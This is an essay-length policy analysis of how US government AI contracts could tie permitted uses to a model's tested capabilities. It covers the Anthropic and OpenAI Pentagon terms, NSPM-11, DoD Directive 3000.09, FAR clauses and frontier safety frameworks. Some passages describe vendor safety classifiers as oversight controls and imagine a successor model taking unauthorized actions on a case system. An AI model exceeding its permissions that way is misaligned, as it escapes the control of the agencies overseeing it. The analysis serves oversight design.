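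Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense, but said that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On surveillance, the company argued that the law did not yet account for what models can do. A government may lawfully hold or buy many separate records about a person, and the work of reading them used to limit what it could learn. A model can read them in bulk and assemble a detailed picture of the person's life. An any-lawful-use term permits this if each step is legal.

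Tillipman adds that even if the law were up to date, the government would still decide what "lawful" means when it uses the model, and a contractor that disagreed might not win the argument until months after the operation. That doesn't justify giving contractors a veto, but it weakens the claim that the word "lawful" is enough of a safeguard.

Anthropic's weapons exception was a fixed ban based on models not being reliable enough. If they became reliable enough, the ban would lose its justification but stay in the contract until both sides agreed to remove it. A capability-contingent clause could have matched the reason for the ban more closely by forbidding the use only until a complete weapon system passed an agreed test. Whether the Pentagon would have accepted such a clause probably depends on who would decide if the system had passed. Anthropic would still have a veto if it made that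 decision, but if military testers made it, the company would have to trust their judgment of a model it knew better than they did.

A clause that lifted the ban on mass surveillance at a certain test score would not have addressed Anthropic's objection, which depended on the law changing. A more accurate model would make such surveillance more effective, so better performance could strengthen the case against it.

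The talks collapsed in late February. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces several paragraphs of the contract and describes other parts in the company's own words. Some of the firmest promises appear only in those descriptions.

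The quoted contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes". OpenAI lists three "red lines", one of which rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract's wording is narrower, forbidding the model from independently directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

How much OpenAI's contract wording forbids depends on how one reads DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. On that reading, the wording rules out very little.

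The defense official who spoke to NOTUS described the directive as stricter, saying it keeps a human operator "in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. If that were correct, the contract would rule out many uses. The congressional account fits the directive's text better, because the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further intervention and sets out how officials can approve them. The published contract doesn't specify which reading the parties intended.

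OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. That phrase comes from the company's answers to questions, not from the contract text it published. The published text cites the January 25, 2023 version of the weapons directive, Directive 3000.09, but it cites an executive order on intelligence and several surveillance laws without specifying a version. Unless the unpublished text adds relevant terms, the evidence that later changes would not affect the contract is stronger for the weapons directive than for the surveillance rules.

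A freeze also does not account for changes in the model. If a successor model makes a previously impractical form of analysis easy, the frozen rules still do not cover it.

#### The March amendment

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced extra language on March 2 stating that, consistent with applicable laws, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends this to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The reference to purchased data addresses the kind of gap that worried Anthropic, since it can forbid a use of the data even where buying it is legal.

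The word "intentionally" leaves a different gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarize a foreign company's messages, and the summary includes a detailed profile of an American who works there. The analyst didn't intend to monitor an American. Tillipman warns that compliance could then depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the model produces, and that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests defining surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental results, or adding procedures for handling them.

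This gap probably grows as models improve. A weak model might mention the employee's name, while a stronger one could connect that name to hundreds of other documents without being asked. The analyst's intention would be the same either way, so the contract would treat both cases alike.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use its services under this agreement. Serving them "would require a new agreement". This condition depends on the customer rather than the model, but a capability-contingent clause could work the same way. The parties could agree that a model able to operate computers unsupervised also requires a new agreement, so that they would have to negotiate before anyone used the new ability.

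#### Cloud-only deployment and the safety stack

OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud. It does not install models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device.

That argument works best for a weapon that must operate without a connection. The congressional *Defense Primer* says that autonomous weapons could allow operations where communications are degraded or denied, and a cloud model would be useless there. But a weapon with a working connection could, in principle, receive instructions from a model in a data center. Cloud deployment also doesn't stop a model from recommending targets to people. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs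 on classified networks.

Limiting where a model runs has a practical advantage over limiting what its users intend, because either side can establish where the model is running, while a dispute over what an analyst meant to do could last for months.

OpenAI places more weight on its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs itself. The company keeps "full discretion" over them and can update its classifiers. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and security-cleared safety researchers are also involved. If a successor model gained a dangerous ability, OpenAI could tighten the safeguards at once without amending the contract.

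Of the published terms, this arrangement adapts most easily to a new ability. But OpenAI alone decides whether to change the safeguards, and the published text neither requires it to act nor sets a capability threshold for tightening or relaxing them. The text also doesn't settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which Tillipman identifies as an unresolved conflict with the any-lawful-use term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguards therefore depend partly on OpenAI's bargaining power, which could shrink if a competitor offered an equally good model with fewer restrictions.

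### Memorandum 11 and vendor control

President Trump made this conflict harder to avoid on June 5, 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to keep companies from controlling AI systems that agency staff depend on. No company or adversary may have the ability to block, disable, degrade, or "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

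The sentence's approval requirement could apply only to modifications or to everything in the list. Under the first reading, no company would be allowed to have the ability to disable a system, even with approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the second reading, since it says that no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system without prior approval.

Even the milder version goes further than an ordinary contract promise, because Trump told agencies to make sure that companies do not possess the capability. A vendor's promise never to switch off a model might not be enough, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can normally stop it whatever the contract says. To meet the demand literally, an agency would probably need a copy of the model on government-controlled servers, or a technical barrier that keeps the vendor from acting alone.

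OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with this. Its safety stack is partly meant to prevent certain uses, and the company can change the classifiers as it chooses. The Pentagon could argue that it approved the safeguards when it signed the agreement. That argument is weaker for a classifier that OpenAI adds later, especially if it blocks a lawful operation.

Under the memorandum, a capability-contingent clause that let the developer switch off a function after a bad test result would need the government's approval, perhaps in the contract itself. A clause that required the contracting officer to restrict the function would be easier to defend, because the government would be limiting its own use.

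Under Memorandum 11, the government has to approve a material modification in advance, so an agency could withhold approval until it had tested the new version. By contrast, the notice that GSA requires can arrive when the changed model is already in use. But the memorandum does not define "materially modify", so the vendor may again be the first to decide whether a change counts. If routine safety updates, such as a new classifier, each need approval, a developer may also have to leave a known weakness open while officials consider the request.

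The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts in which those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year each. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a threat to AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer might reasonably worry that asking for a capability-contingent clause would look like part of such a pattern.

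Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a more careful approach, citing its testing requirements and its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The text supports him on testing. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard testing methods for White House review. The surveillance ban adds less because it again depends on what the law already forbids. Trump wanted more control over the quality of the systems but did not want suppliers to decide how the government would use them.

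### Weapons that already have to pass tests

Directive 3000.09 is the closest existing defense policy to a capability-contingent rule. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the military puts them into operational use. Before the second approval, the officials check that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it.

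Testing continues after approval. When the military changes a weapon that has completed its first operational tests, it must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for "new operating states", and the director of operational testing can order further tests of how the weapon behaves in them. The weapon needs another senior review if its new algorithms differ so much that they fall outside the original approval, or if its targets or mission change substantially.

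The directive contains versions of all five parts of a capability-contingent clause. The trigger is a proposal to field a weapon, or a substantial change to one. Tests provide the measurement, and senior officials are the judge. Their approval allows fielding, and by default the weapon stays out of use. The directive sets no pass mark, but it requires the under secretary for research to oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It shows that the Pentagon is willing to make permission depend on evidence, at least when its own officials judge it.

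The rule has limits that matter for commercial AI. It covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a document reader that learned to close complaints. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so a model's ability to build software attacks would not trigger it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, still need testing but not the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, though that waiver does not mention the directive's separate testing requirements. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials apply the rule. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

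A directive also does not automatically bind a vendor or give it rights. OpenAI's contract incorporates part of this one by requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This is the only quoted term in the agreement that depends on how a system performs. The contract refers to "systems" where the directive refers to "weapon systems", so OpenAI might argue that the duty covers more than weapons, but the contract's reference to the directive makes that argument hard to win.

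#### The 2026 revision

Memorandum 11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year afterward because AI is improving quickly. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, since a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

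Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that he doubted the 90-day schedule allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases as a result.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, welcomes the annual review as the first fixed schedule for revising the policy. It argues that the revision will matter only if the Pentagon updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definition over starting again. A contract that uses the directive's terms would inherit any uncertainty about which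 systems they cover.

An annual review still follows the calendar, so if a model gained an important ability a month after one review, the policy might not address it for another eleven months. The revision could also test OpenAI's claim about frozen rules. If the new directive required less testing, OpenAI could point to the 2023 date in its contract and insist on the old standard, and the Pentagon might reply that its current policy governs.

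### What changes when the model improves

The table sorts the terms by what they depend on. It includes exceptions that Anthropic requested and the Pentagon rejected, and two government policies that are not contract terms.

| Term or rule | What it depends on | Effect of a new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | The law, as the government interprets it | Permitted uses grow with the model |
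| Anthropic's two exceptions | The named use | None; the bans stay |
| OpenAI's weapons limit | Law and Pentagon policy | None |
| OpenAI's surveillance limit | The law and the user's intention | None |
| Cloud-only deployment | Where the model runs | None |
| New agreement for the NSA | Which agency is the customer | None |
| OpenAI's safety stack | OpenAI's judgment | OpenAI may change the safeguards |
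| Memorandum 11's limit on vendors | Who can control or change the system | Approval needed if a material modification brings the ability |
| Directive 3000.09, partly repeated in OpenAI's contract | Tests and official review | Retesting and perhaps a new approval, for weapons only |

Only the terms in the last row make permission depend on how well a system performs. For all other military uses of a model, from reading documents to planning operations, the published terms would let staff use a new ability as soon as it arrived, if the use was lawful and the vendor's safeguards did not block it.

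The 30-day target leaves little time to discover such an ability. The 30 days begin when the developer releases a model to the public and end when the military has it in service. In that time, officials also have to approve the model's security, connect it to military networks and settle any contract changes. GSA's clause, by contrast, sets a target of at least 30 days for evaluation alone for a major version.

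At the recent pace of one record-setting model about every six weeks, a team that took the full 30 days would have 12 days before the next one arrived, and the Pentagon wants models from several vendors at once. Ten days might be enough to run an automated set of office tasks, but not to learn how a weapon behaves against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. The memo makes no exception for models inside weapons, so a program that replaced such a model with every release would either miss the 30-day target or rush the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires.

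Testing could start before a model is released. An executive order of June 2, as Klare describes it, lets the NSA decide when a system reaches the threshold of a "covered frontier model", and developers can then voluntarily submit it for government review before release. Crossing this capability threshold does not change any contract. But if the Pentagon could use the review results, its testers would not have to start from scratch on release day.

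A contract could also separate delivery of a model from permission to use it, as the illustrative clause for the document reader does. The Pentagon would receive the latest model within 30 days, and its testers could take 60 days to evaluate the one function that needed testing.

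## What room does procurement law leave for changing a contract?

Procurement law gives an agency plenty of room to agree at signing that a contract's rules will change with the model, but much less room to impose new rules later. Under the terms that govern most AI purchases, the agency can end a contract or decline to renew it on its own, but it needs the contractor's consent to rewrite it. For example, a 60-day test period before staff may use a new function is fairly easy to include in the original contract, but the agency would have to bargain to add that period once the model has arrived.

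| Tool | Who decides | Cost to the agency | Can new evidence about a model set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes clause in a noncommercial contract | Contracting officer alone | A price adjustment | Yes |
| Changes paragraph in a commercial contract | Both parties | Whatever they negotiate | Only if the contractor agrees |
| Engineering change proposal | Contractor proposes, agency approves | A negotiated price | Yes, if the agency controls the design |
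| Option | Agency | The price set at signing | Yes, but only when the option falls due |
| Termination for convenience | Agency | Payment for work done, plus reasonable closing costs | Yes, at any time |
| Termination for cause | Agency, usually after allowing time for a fix | Little, if the decision stands | Only if it reveals a breach or a doubt the contractor can't answer |
| Modular contracting | Agency, when it plans the purchase | More competitions to run | Yes, before the next stage |

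### Changing the terms

In a traditional, noncommercial contract, the contracting officer can order a change without the contractor's agreement. The FAR's changes clause for fixed-price services lets the officer change the description of the work and the time and place of performance, within the contract's general scope. The contractor has to carry out the order, but can claim an "equitable adjustment", a new price or schedule that reflects the cost of the change. The officer doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong. If the agency in the running example had bought its document reader this way, the officer could respond to a worrying test result by ordering the integrator to turn off computer control, and the agency would pay for the work.

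Under most AI contracts, the agency cannot change the terms on its own because it buys the models as commercial products or services. FAR Part 12 requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs, and developers already sell their models to the public. The standard commercial clause, FAR 52.212-4, allows changes to the terms "only by written agreement of the parties". This protects a company that sells one product to thousands of customers from having to redesign it for one of them.

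The rule on changes has so far survived the government's rewrite of the FAR. Agencies began using the new text in 2025 through temporary deviations, and formal rulemaking followed in June 2026 (OMB, 2026). The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) moves the rule from paragraph (c) to paragraph (d) but keeps its wording. Military contracting officers have used the overhauled Part 12 since February 1, 2026, under a DoD class deviation.

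The wording could still change. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) says the September proposals cover commercial purchases and options but give no date for final rules. The law firm's status page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), says the proposals go further than the temporary text.

Two clauses for updating technology show how much the type of contract matters. One comes from VETS, a government-wide contract for buying IT services from veteran-owned small businesses. As reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Technical Refreshment Clause in Contracts*, it lets the contracting officer "order changes within the scope of the contract" to improve performance or react to new technology. The clause in Law Insider's *Technical Refreshment* allows changes for the same two reasons, but they must be "consistent with FAR 52.212-4", so the contractor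 has to agree. Even the VETS clause is a poor tool for dealing with a single vendor's dangerous AI model, because the changes must benefit all the contractors rather than one or a few of them.

#### The price of consent

A contractor that agrees to a new term can ask for something in return. For GSA's own clauses, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows contracting officers to add a new rule to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor receives something of value, such as more money or a longer deadline. The document-reading agency would probably have to pay for a capability-contingent clause if it added one in the second year, when the integrator would already know that the agency needed it.

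But the government has leverage too. In April 2026, GSA told its contracting officers to add a clause on diversity programs to existing contracts by July 24. *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (Koses, 2026) required them to make "every effort" to get the contractor's signature. If a contractor refused, the officer had to consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs or should end. A company that depends on federal revenue may well sign under those conditions.

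Changes of this kind are routine. SOSi (2026), a government contractor, posted a modification to a contract that runs from July 2018 to June 2028. The modification reflects a policy against paper straws and the withdrawal of executive orders on equal employment and sustainability. It took effect as a "bilateral" agreement, the form an agency would use to add a capability threshold.

The threat to leave works only if the agency can do without the product. An agency with another approved model ready could use the threat to win better terms. The Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude from systems that missions relied on suggests that some agencies would have less bargaining power.

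### Writing the clause in from the start

If both sides accept a capability-contingent clause at signing, applying it later doesn't change the contract's terms. The integrator has already agreed that computer control will stay off if a test gives a certain result, so the contracting officer can apply the clause without another signature.

Part 12 still makes it awkward to add an unusual clause. Contracting officers can tailor the changes and termination paragraphs of FAR 52.212-4 to match "customary commercial practice", but no common practice exists yet for capability thresholds. Otherwise, an extra clause needs an approved deviation or an instruction in the agency's own supplement to the FAR. Bradley explains in *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* that a class deviation now generally needs approval from the FAR Council, which writes the regulation.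 An individual deviation, which covers only one contract, would suit a pilot better.

The agency could also write the limit into its schedule of services, the list of what the contractor must supply. The schedule could specify "document analysis by a model that cannot act on other systems without written approval". Because this wording describes the service rather than adding a clause, it may avoid the restriction on extra clauses, but a contracting officer would want legal advice before relying on that distinction.

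The schedule also takes precedence if parts of the contract conflict. FAR 52.212-4 ranks it first, addenda (where a software license usually goes) fourth, and the specification eighth and last. If the agency puts its threshold in the specification and the vendor's license lets the vendor enable new features at will, the license prevails.

Under commercial procurement rules, an agency also generally can't require a software company to hand over technical information that the company doesn't customarily give the public. A developer could argue that this covers unpublished test results. The word "generally" allows for some exceptions, but the agency would do better to negotiate access before signing.

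### Options, exits and buying in stages

An agency has no duty to exercise an option, and the contractor can't refuse if it does. But to exercise an option properly, the agency has to accept it as written. It can't extend the document-reading contract for a year and add new supervision rules in the same notice unless the contractor agrees. It can tell the contractor that it won't extend the contract without a separate, signed change, as with the White House's "unbiased AI" terms.

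Fixed timing is a weakness of options that only extend the contract. Suppose the three-year document-reading contract had one base year and two option years, and the successor model arrived in month 14. The agency would have extended the contract two months earlier, and its next chance to decline an extension would be ten months away.

An option works better if it covers an ability instead of a year. The original contract could price computer control separately and let the agency buy it after the model passed a test on a copy of the case system. The Army has long bought equipment in a similar way. GovConWire's *W911SR 17 R 0005 RFP NGCD1 AVCAD* (2017), a solicitation for chemical detectors, planned 27 months of development, 21 months of low-rate production and six years of full-rate production. The contract included government testing, and both production stages were options, so the Army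 could stop before production if the detectors performed poorly. An option for computer control would let an agency loosen its rules without reopening the contract, but it wouldn't help with an ability the contract hadn't priced.

#### Termination

FAR 52.212-4 lets the government terminate a contract "or any part hereof" for its own convenience. The government then pays the contractor a share of the price equal to the share of work completed, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If the document reader cost $3 million over three years and the agency ended the contract halfway through, it would owe about $1.5 million in total for the work, plus items such as the integrator's fee for canceling server space early. The integrator wouldn't receive the profit it expected from the other 18 months.

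The agency doesn't need proof of danger to do this, so even an uncertain test result could be enough. It can also end just part of the contract. If computer control has its own line in the schedule, the agency can drop it and keep the reading service, but if the contract lists "the model" as a single item, there may be no separate part to drop.

Traditional contracts use a more complex settlement process under FAR Part 49. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) summarizes a proposed rule that would shorten that process's deadlines and focus audits on riskier settlements. Commercial contracts don't use Part 49, so this change wouldn't affect most AI purchases.

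A model's new ability isn't in itself grounds for termination for cause. Even when the contractor has failed to meet the contract's terms, the government usually has to send a notice giving it time to fix the problem. However, the government can also terminate for cause if the contractor doesn't provide "adequate assurances of future performance" when asked. If the contract forbids the model from changing records and a government test shows that its successor can do so, the agency could ask the integrator how it will prevent this, without waiting for the model to change a record. Without that prohibition in the contract, the agency would have little basis for the request. A mistaken termination for cause counts as a termination for convenience, so an agency that overstates its case may have to pay the ordinary settlement.

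#### Engineering change proposals and modular contracting

An engineering change proposal is a formal request, used mainly for military equipment, to alter an approved design. The contractor describes the change and its effects on performance, cost and schedule, and the government decides whether to adopt it. For example, if a vehicle's brake proves weak in testing, the government can ask the contractor to propose a new one.

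The method assumes that the government controls the approved design. An agency that rents a commercial model usually doesn't control it, since the developer can retrain the model or add a filter for all its customers at once. The method would fit better if the agency held its own copy of an open-weight model and the integrator needed approval to replace or retrain it.

In modular contracting, an agency buys an IT system in successive parts that work together. Under a 1996 law, agencies should use it for major systems where they can, and should aim to award each part within 180 days of asking for bids and receive it within 18 months. The agency can use what it learns from one part to write the requirements for the next. For example, it could buy document-reading software now and hold a separate competition for case-handling software once it has tested models that act on their own.

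Modular contracting adds work and creates a risk that the parts won't fit together. Even 180 days is long by AI standards, since about four record-setting models would come out in that period at the recent pace. Modular contracting also doesn't stop the reading service from changing. If the developer replaces the model in the first part with one that can operate a computer, the agency has acquired some of the second part without a competition.

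### Technology refresh clauses

Agencies want technology refresh clauses so that they can keep buying current products under long contracts. The Army's current hardware contract, for example, runs to September 2030, with an option to extend it to 2035, and requires contractors to refresh their catalogs throughout, according to Army CHESS's *ITES-4H Ordering Guide* (2025). Without that requirement, the Army could still be choosing from 2025 computers in 2034.

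These clauses usually protect the buyer from an inferior replacement. They don't protect it from one that does too much.

#### What counts as an acceptable replacement

NASA runs SEWP, a government-wide program for buying IT products in which each contract has a ceiling of $20 billion. The *SEWP V Conformed Contract* (2026) lets NASA require contractors to offer "state-of-the-art versions" of hardware and software they have agreed to sell, and contractors have 30 days to respond with a proposal. If a contractor can no longer supply a product its contract requires it to offer, the substitute must have the original's functions and "meet or exceed" its rated performance.

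The National Institutes of Health has run a similar program, CIO-CS, which NITAAC's *CIO-CS* page lists as extended through October 29, 2026. Its clause, as copied in Law Insider's *Technology Refreshment*, requires evidence that a replacement offers "equal to or greater functionality". The contracting officer has "sole discretion" to accept or reject the replacement, and can ask the contractor to show that it meets the customer's needs more economically and efficiently.

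Both clauses preserve the discount but don't fix the price of the replacement. With a 10% discount, for example, the government would pay a SEWP contractor $90 for a product listed at $100 and $135 for a replacement listed at $150. NASA has other rules to keep prices in line with the market, and it can remove an item that isn't reasonably priced, but an agency that wants the next model at the same price needs to specify that separately.

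The Department of Transportation's clause, *1252.239-90 Technology Upgrades/Refreshment* (2022), depends less on a comparison with the old product. The contractor proposes an upgrade and describes its advantages and disadvantages, its effect on price and performance, and the contract terms that would have to change. The department can test the upgrade for up to 90 days. The contractor must keep performing under the existing contract until the department accepts the upgrade. If the contracting officer refuses it, that decision is final. If the department accepts, the price can go up or down.

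#### Why "better" seemed safe

For most IT equipment, it makes sense for the clause to set only a minimum, because it needs to stop the contractor from supplying something cheaper and worse. If the replacement laptop has twice the memory, the agency can leave half of it unused, and a faster printer has the same function as a slower one.

A model's extra ability is harder to leave unused, because it may be part of how the model does the job. Better planning and tool use can help a model find the right passage in a 900-page file, but the same skills can also help it open the case system and close a complaint. An agency could easily have accepted GLM 5.3, the model that built working attacks on Firefox, as an improved document reader.

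The document reader's successor would probably pass under NASA's wording, because it has every function of the original, performs better and comes from the integrator at the same discount. NASA can remove an item for being out of scope, overpriced, out of date or missing technical information, but the listed grounds don't include danger. A contractor must state in its proposal whether a product is Energy Star compliant, but doesn't have to list what the product can do that the old one couldn't.

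The Transportation clause would serve the agency better, since it requires a description of disadvantages and allows time for a test. Its main problem is that the developer may retire the old model before the test ends. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a full 90-day test that began on the day of the notice would run about a month past the retirement. During that month, the integrator would still have to supply a model that was no longer available.

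A small addition would make a refresh clause capability-contingent. Besides the usual minimum for reading performance, the contract could set a maximum on what the system is allowed to do. In the illustrative clause for the document reader, for example, computer control stays off until the contracting officer approves it. The agency could raise the maximum after testing.

NASA's contract is a useful precedent for enforcing such a term without a second negotiation. When a contractor proposes new technology, NASA can approve all or part of the proposal and "unilaterally modify the contract" so that agencies can order it. The contractors accepted this power when they signed. A capability-contingent clause could give a contracting officer a similar right to accept the successor for reading but not for computer control.

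### How far a change can go

An agency and its contractor can't change a contract so much that it becomes a different contract, even if both agree. Federal law generally requires agencies to buy through open competition, and a change that large would let the agency give new work to its existing contractor without competition. A rival company can protest that the change was out of scope and that it never had a chance to bid.

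The leading case is *AT&T v. Wiltel*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1993. GSA had given AT&T a ten-year contract for a government telecommunications network. GSA later modified the contract to add T3 circuits, which each carry as much traffic as 28 of the T1 lines it already covered. WilTel, a rival carrier, argued that GSA should have held a new competition, and an administrative board agreed.

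The appeals court reversed the board's decision. It asked whether the modified contract was still substantially the one the companies had competed for, and whether they could have expected this kind of change when they bid. The original competition covered a broad range of telecommunications services, and the contract invited the contractor to propose improvements. Bidders would have expected faster circuits, so GSA didn't need to hold a new competition.

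The decision supports allowing ordinary model upgrades under an existing contract. A successor model that reads documents faster and more accurately resembles the T3 circuit, which provided more of the service the government had already bought. Companies bidding on a three-year AI contract would expect the model to improve.

The answer is less clear if the agency wants to use the successor's other abilities. Suppose it agrees to pay the integrator an extra $2 million for the model to also handle complaints from start to finish. The original solicitation asked for document analysis, so companies that sell case-handling software had no reason to bid, and the companies that did bid might have proposed a different product. The new work also raises the price substantially. A protester would have a strong argument that the agency should have held a separate competition for it.

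A restriction is usually easier to defend than an expansion. If the agency turns off computer control, it is still buying the reading service that companies competed to provide. Letting analysts check one summary in twenty also barely changes the contractor's work, since the agency's own staff do the checking. The scope rule therefore mainly makes it harder to give the model new work.

#### What the original solicitation can do

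The agency can reduce the risk by telling all bidders about the possible change. For the document reader, the solicitation could explain that the agency may later allow the model to act on the case system, name the test the model must pass first, and ask for an option price. Case-handling companies would then know to bid, and the agency could compare prices for both kinds of work before choosing a contractor.

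The description has to be specific enough to inform bidders. A sentence allowing "any capability that future models may acquire" would give them almost nothing to price. Some might stay away, and others might charge extra for the uncertainty. A court could also doubt that bidders could have anticipated a particular change from such a sentence. But a solicitation that lists only computer control won't cover an unexpected ability to design software attacks. The agency can cover more cases by describing the kind of effect it cares about, such as taking actions outside the document system, rather than one product feature.

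Changes to the pass mark matter too. Suppose the solicitation required a model to complete 95% of the test cases without an unauthorized action before it could access the case system, and one company didn't bid because its model couldn't meet that mark. If the agency lowered the mark to 80% soon after signing, that company could reasonably complain that it would have bid under the easier rule. Later changes would be easier to defend if the solicitation included a procedure for updating the test.

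Scope also depends on which contract the agency uses. If the agency places an order under a large government-wide contract, changed work is normally compared with that master contract, which may cover many kinds of IT. The order therefore has more room for changes than a small standalone contract for document analysis, but the work must still be something the master contract offers.

The rule also protects contractors. If the government uses the changes clause in a noncommercial contract to demand an essentially different job, the contractor can treat the order as a breach. For example, an agency couldn't force an integrator hired to summarize files to run its complaints department.

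### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements have few standard terms, which leaves the parties free to design these arrangements. The Defense Department's main authority to use them for prototypes is section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as one of these prototype agreements. Some civilian agencies have similar powers, but the agency in the running example may not.

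The law usually requires that a significant role go to a company that doesn't do traditional defense contracting or to a nonprofit research institution. Otherwise, all the significant participants must be small or nontraditional businesses, the participants must pay at least a third of the cost, or a senior official must approve an exception. AI developers often meet the first condition because most of their work is for commercial customers.

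An agreement can divide the work into milestones and make each payment depend on a result. In a military version of the document reader, the developer might receive its first payment when the model reads test files accurately. The model would get access to a copy of the case system only if it stayed within its permissions during a second test. In a third test, officers could try to trick the model into closing cases, and the result could decide whether the military used it on real ones. The model would therefore gain new permissions by passing tests rather than on set dates.

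Under section 4022, the Pentagon can give a prototype's participants a follow-on production contract without another competition if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. Production is usually worth far more than the prototype, so participants have a strong incentive to pass the tests.

The parties need to define success carefully. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which hears bid protests, upheld Oracle's challenge to a follow-on cloud computing award to REAN Cloud. The Pentagon had announced the award as worth up to $950 million. The challenge succeeded because the original agreement hadn't provided for follow-on production and REAN hadn't finished work that the Army had added to the prototype. Congress has since relaxed the rules on advance notice of follow-on production, but the prototype still has to succeed. An agency that adds a safety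 test partway through the prototype may therefore have to wait for the result before awarding follow-on production.

The opposite danger is that an official moves a model into production because of a surprising new ability. A Pentagon guide issued later in 2018 said that a prototype could count as complete if it met its technical goals, satisfied the agreed measures of success, or produced an especially favorable or unexpected result. An official could treat the new ability as that kind of result. Moving the model into production on that basis would be harder to justify if the agreement's measures of success included limits on the model's behavior.

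Other transaction agreements don't automatically include the FAR's standard terms on changes, termination for convenience, data rights and inspection. An agency that copied only the milestones from the example above could find a dangerous capability after the second test and have no clear right to restrict the model or end the agreement. If the developer then met the next milestone as written, the agency would still owe the payment.

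## Could AI companies' safety frameworks supply the thresholds?

The frameworks could supply some of the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and an agency could copy definitions from these into a contract. The definitions are most useful for abilities such as hacking or weapons design, and they leave out most of what worries an agency buying an AI system to read documents. Each company also decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite its framework without asking customers.

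### If a model can do this, then the company must do that

In a safety framework, a company names an ability that could cause severe harm, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then promises strong security for the model during development and protection against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it promises safeguards during development even if it has no plan to release the model.

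The threshold describes what a model could do in the world, and test scores only approximate that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" that combines scores with expert opinion and other evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That caution is sensible when the concern is danger, but it would be a poor basis for loosening a rule, because a model can receive the label without having shown the ability.

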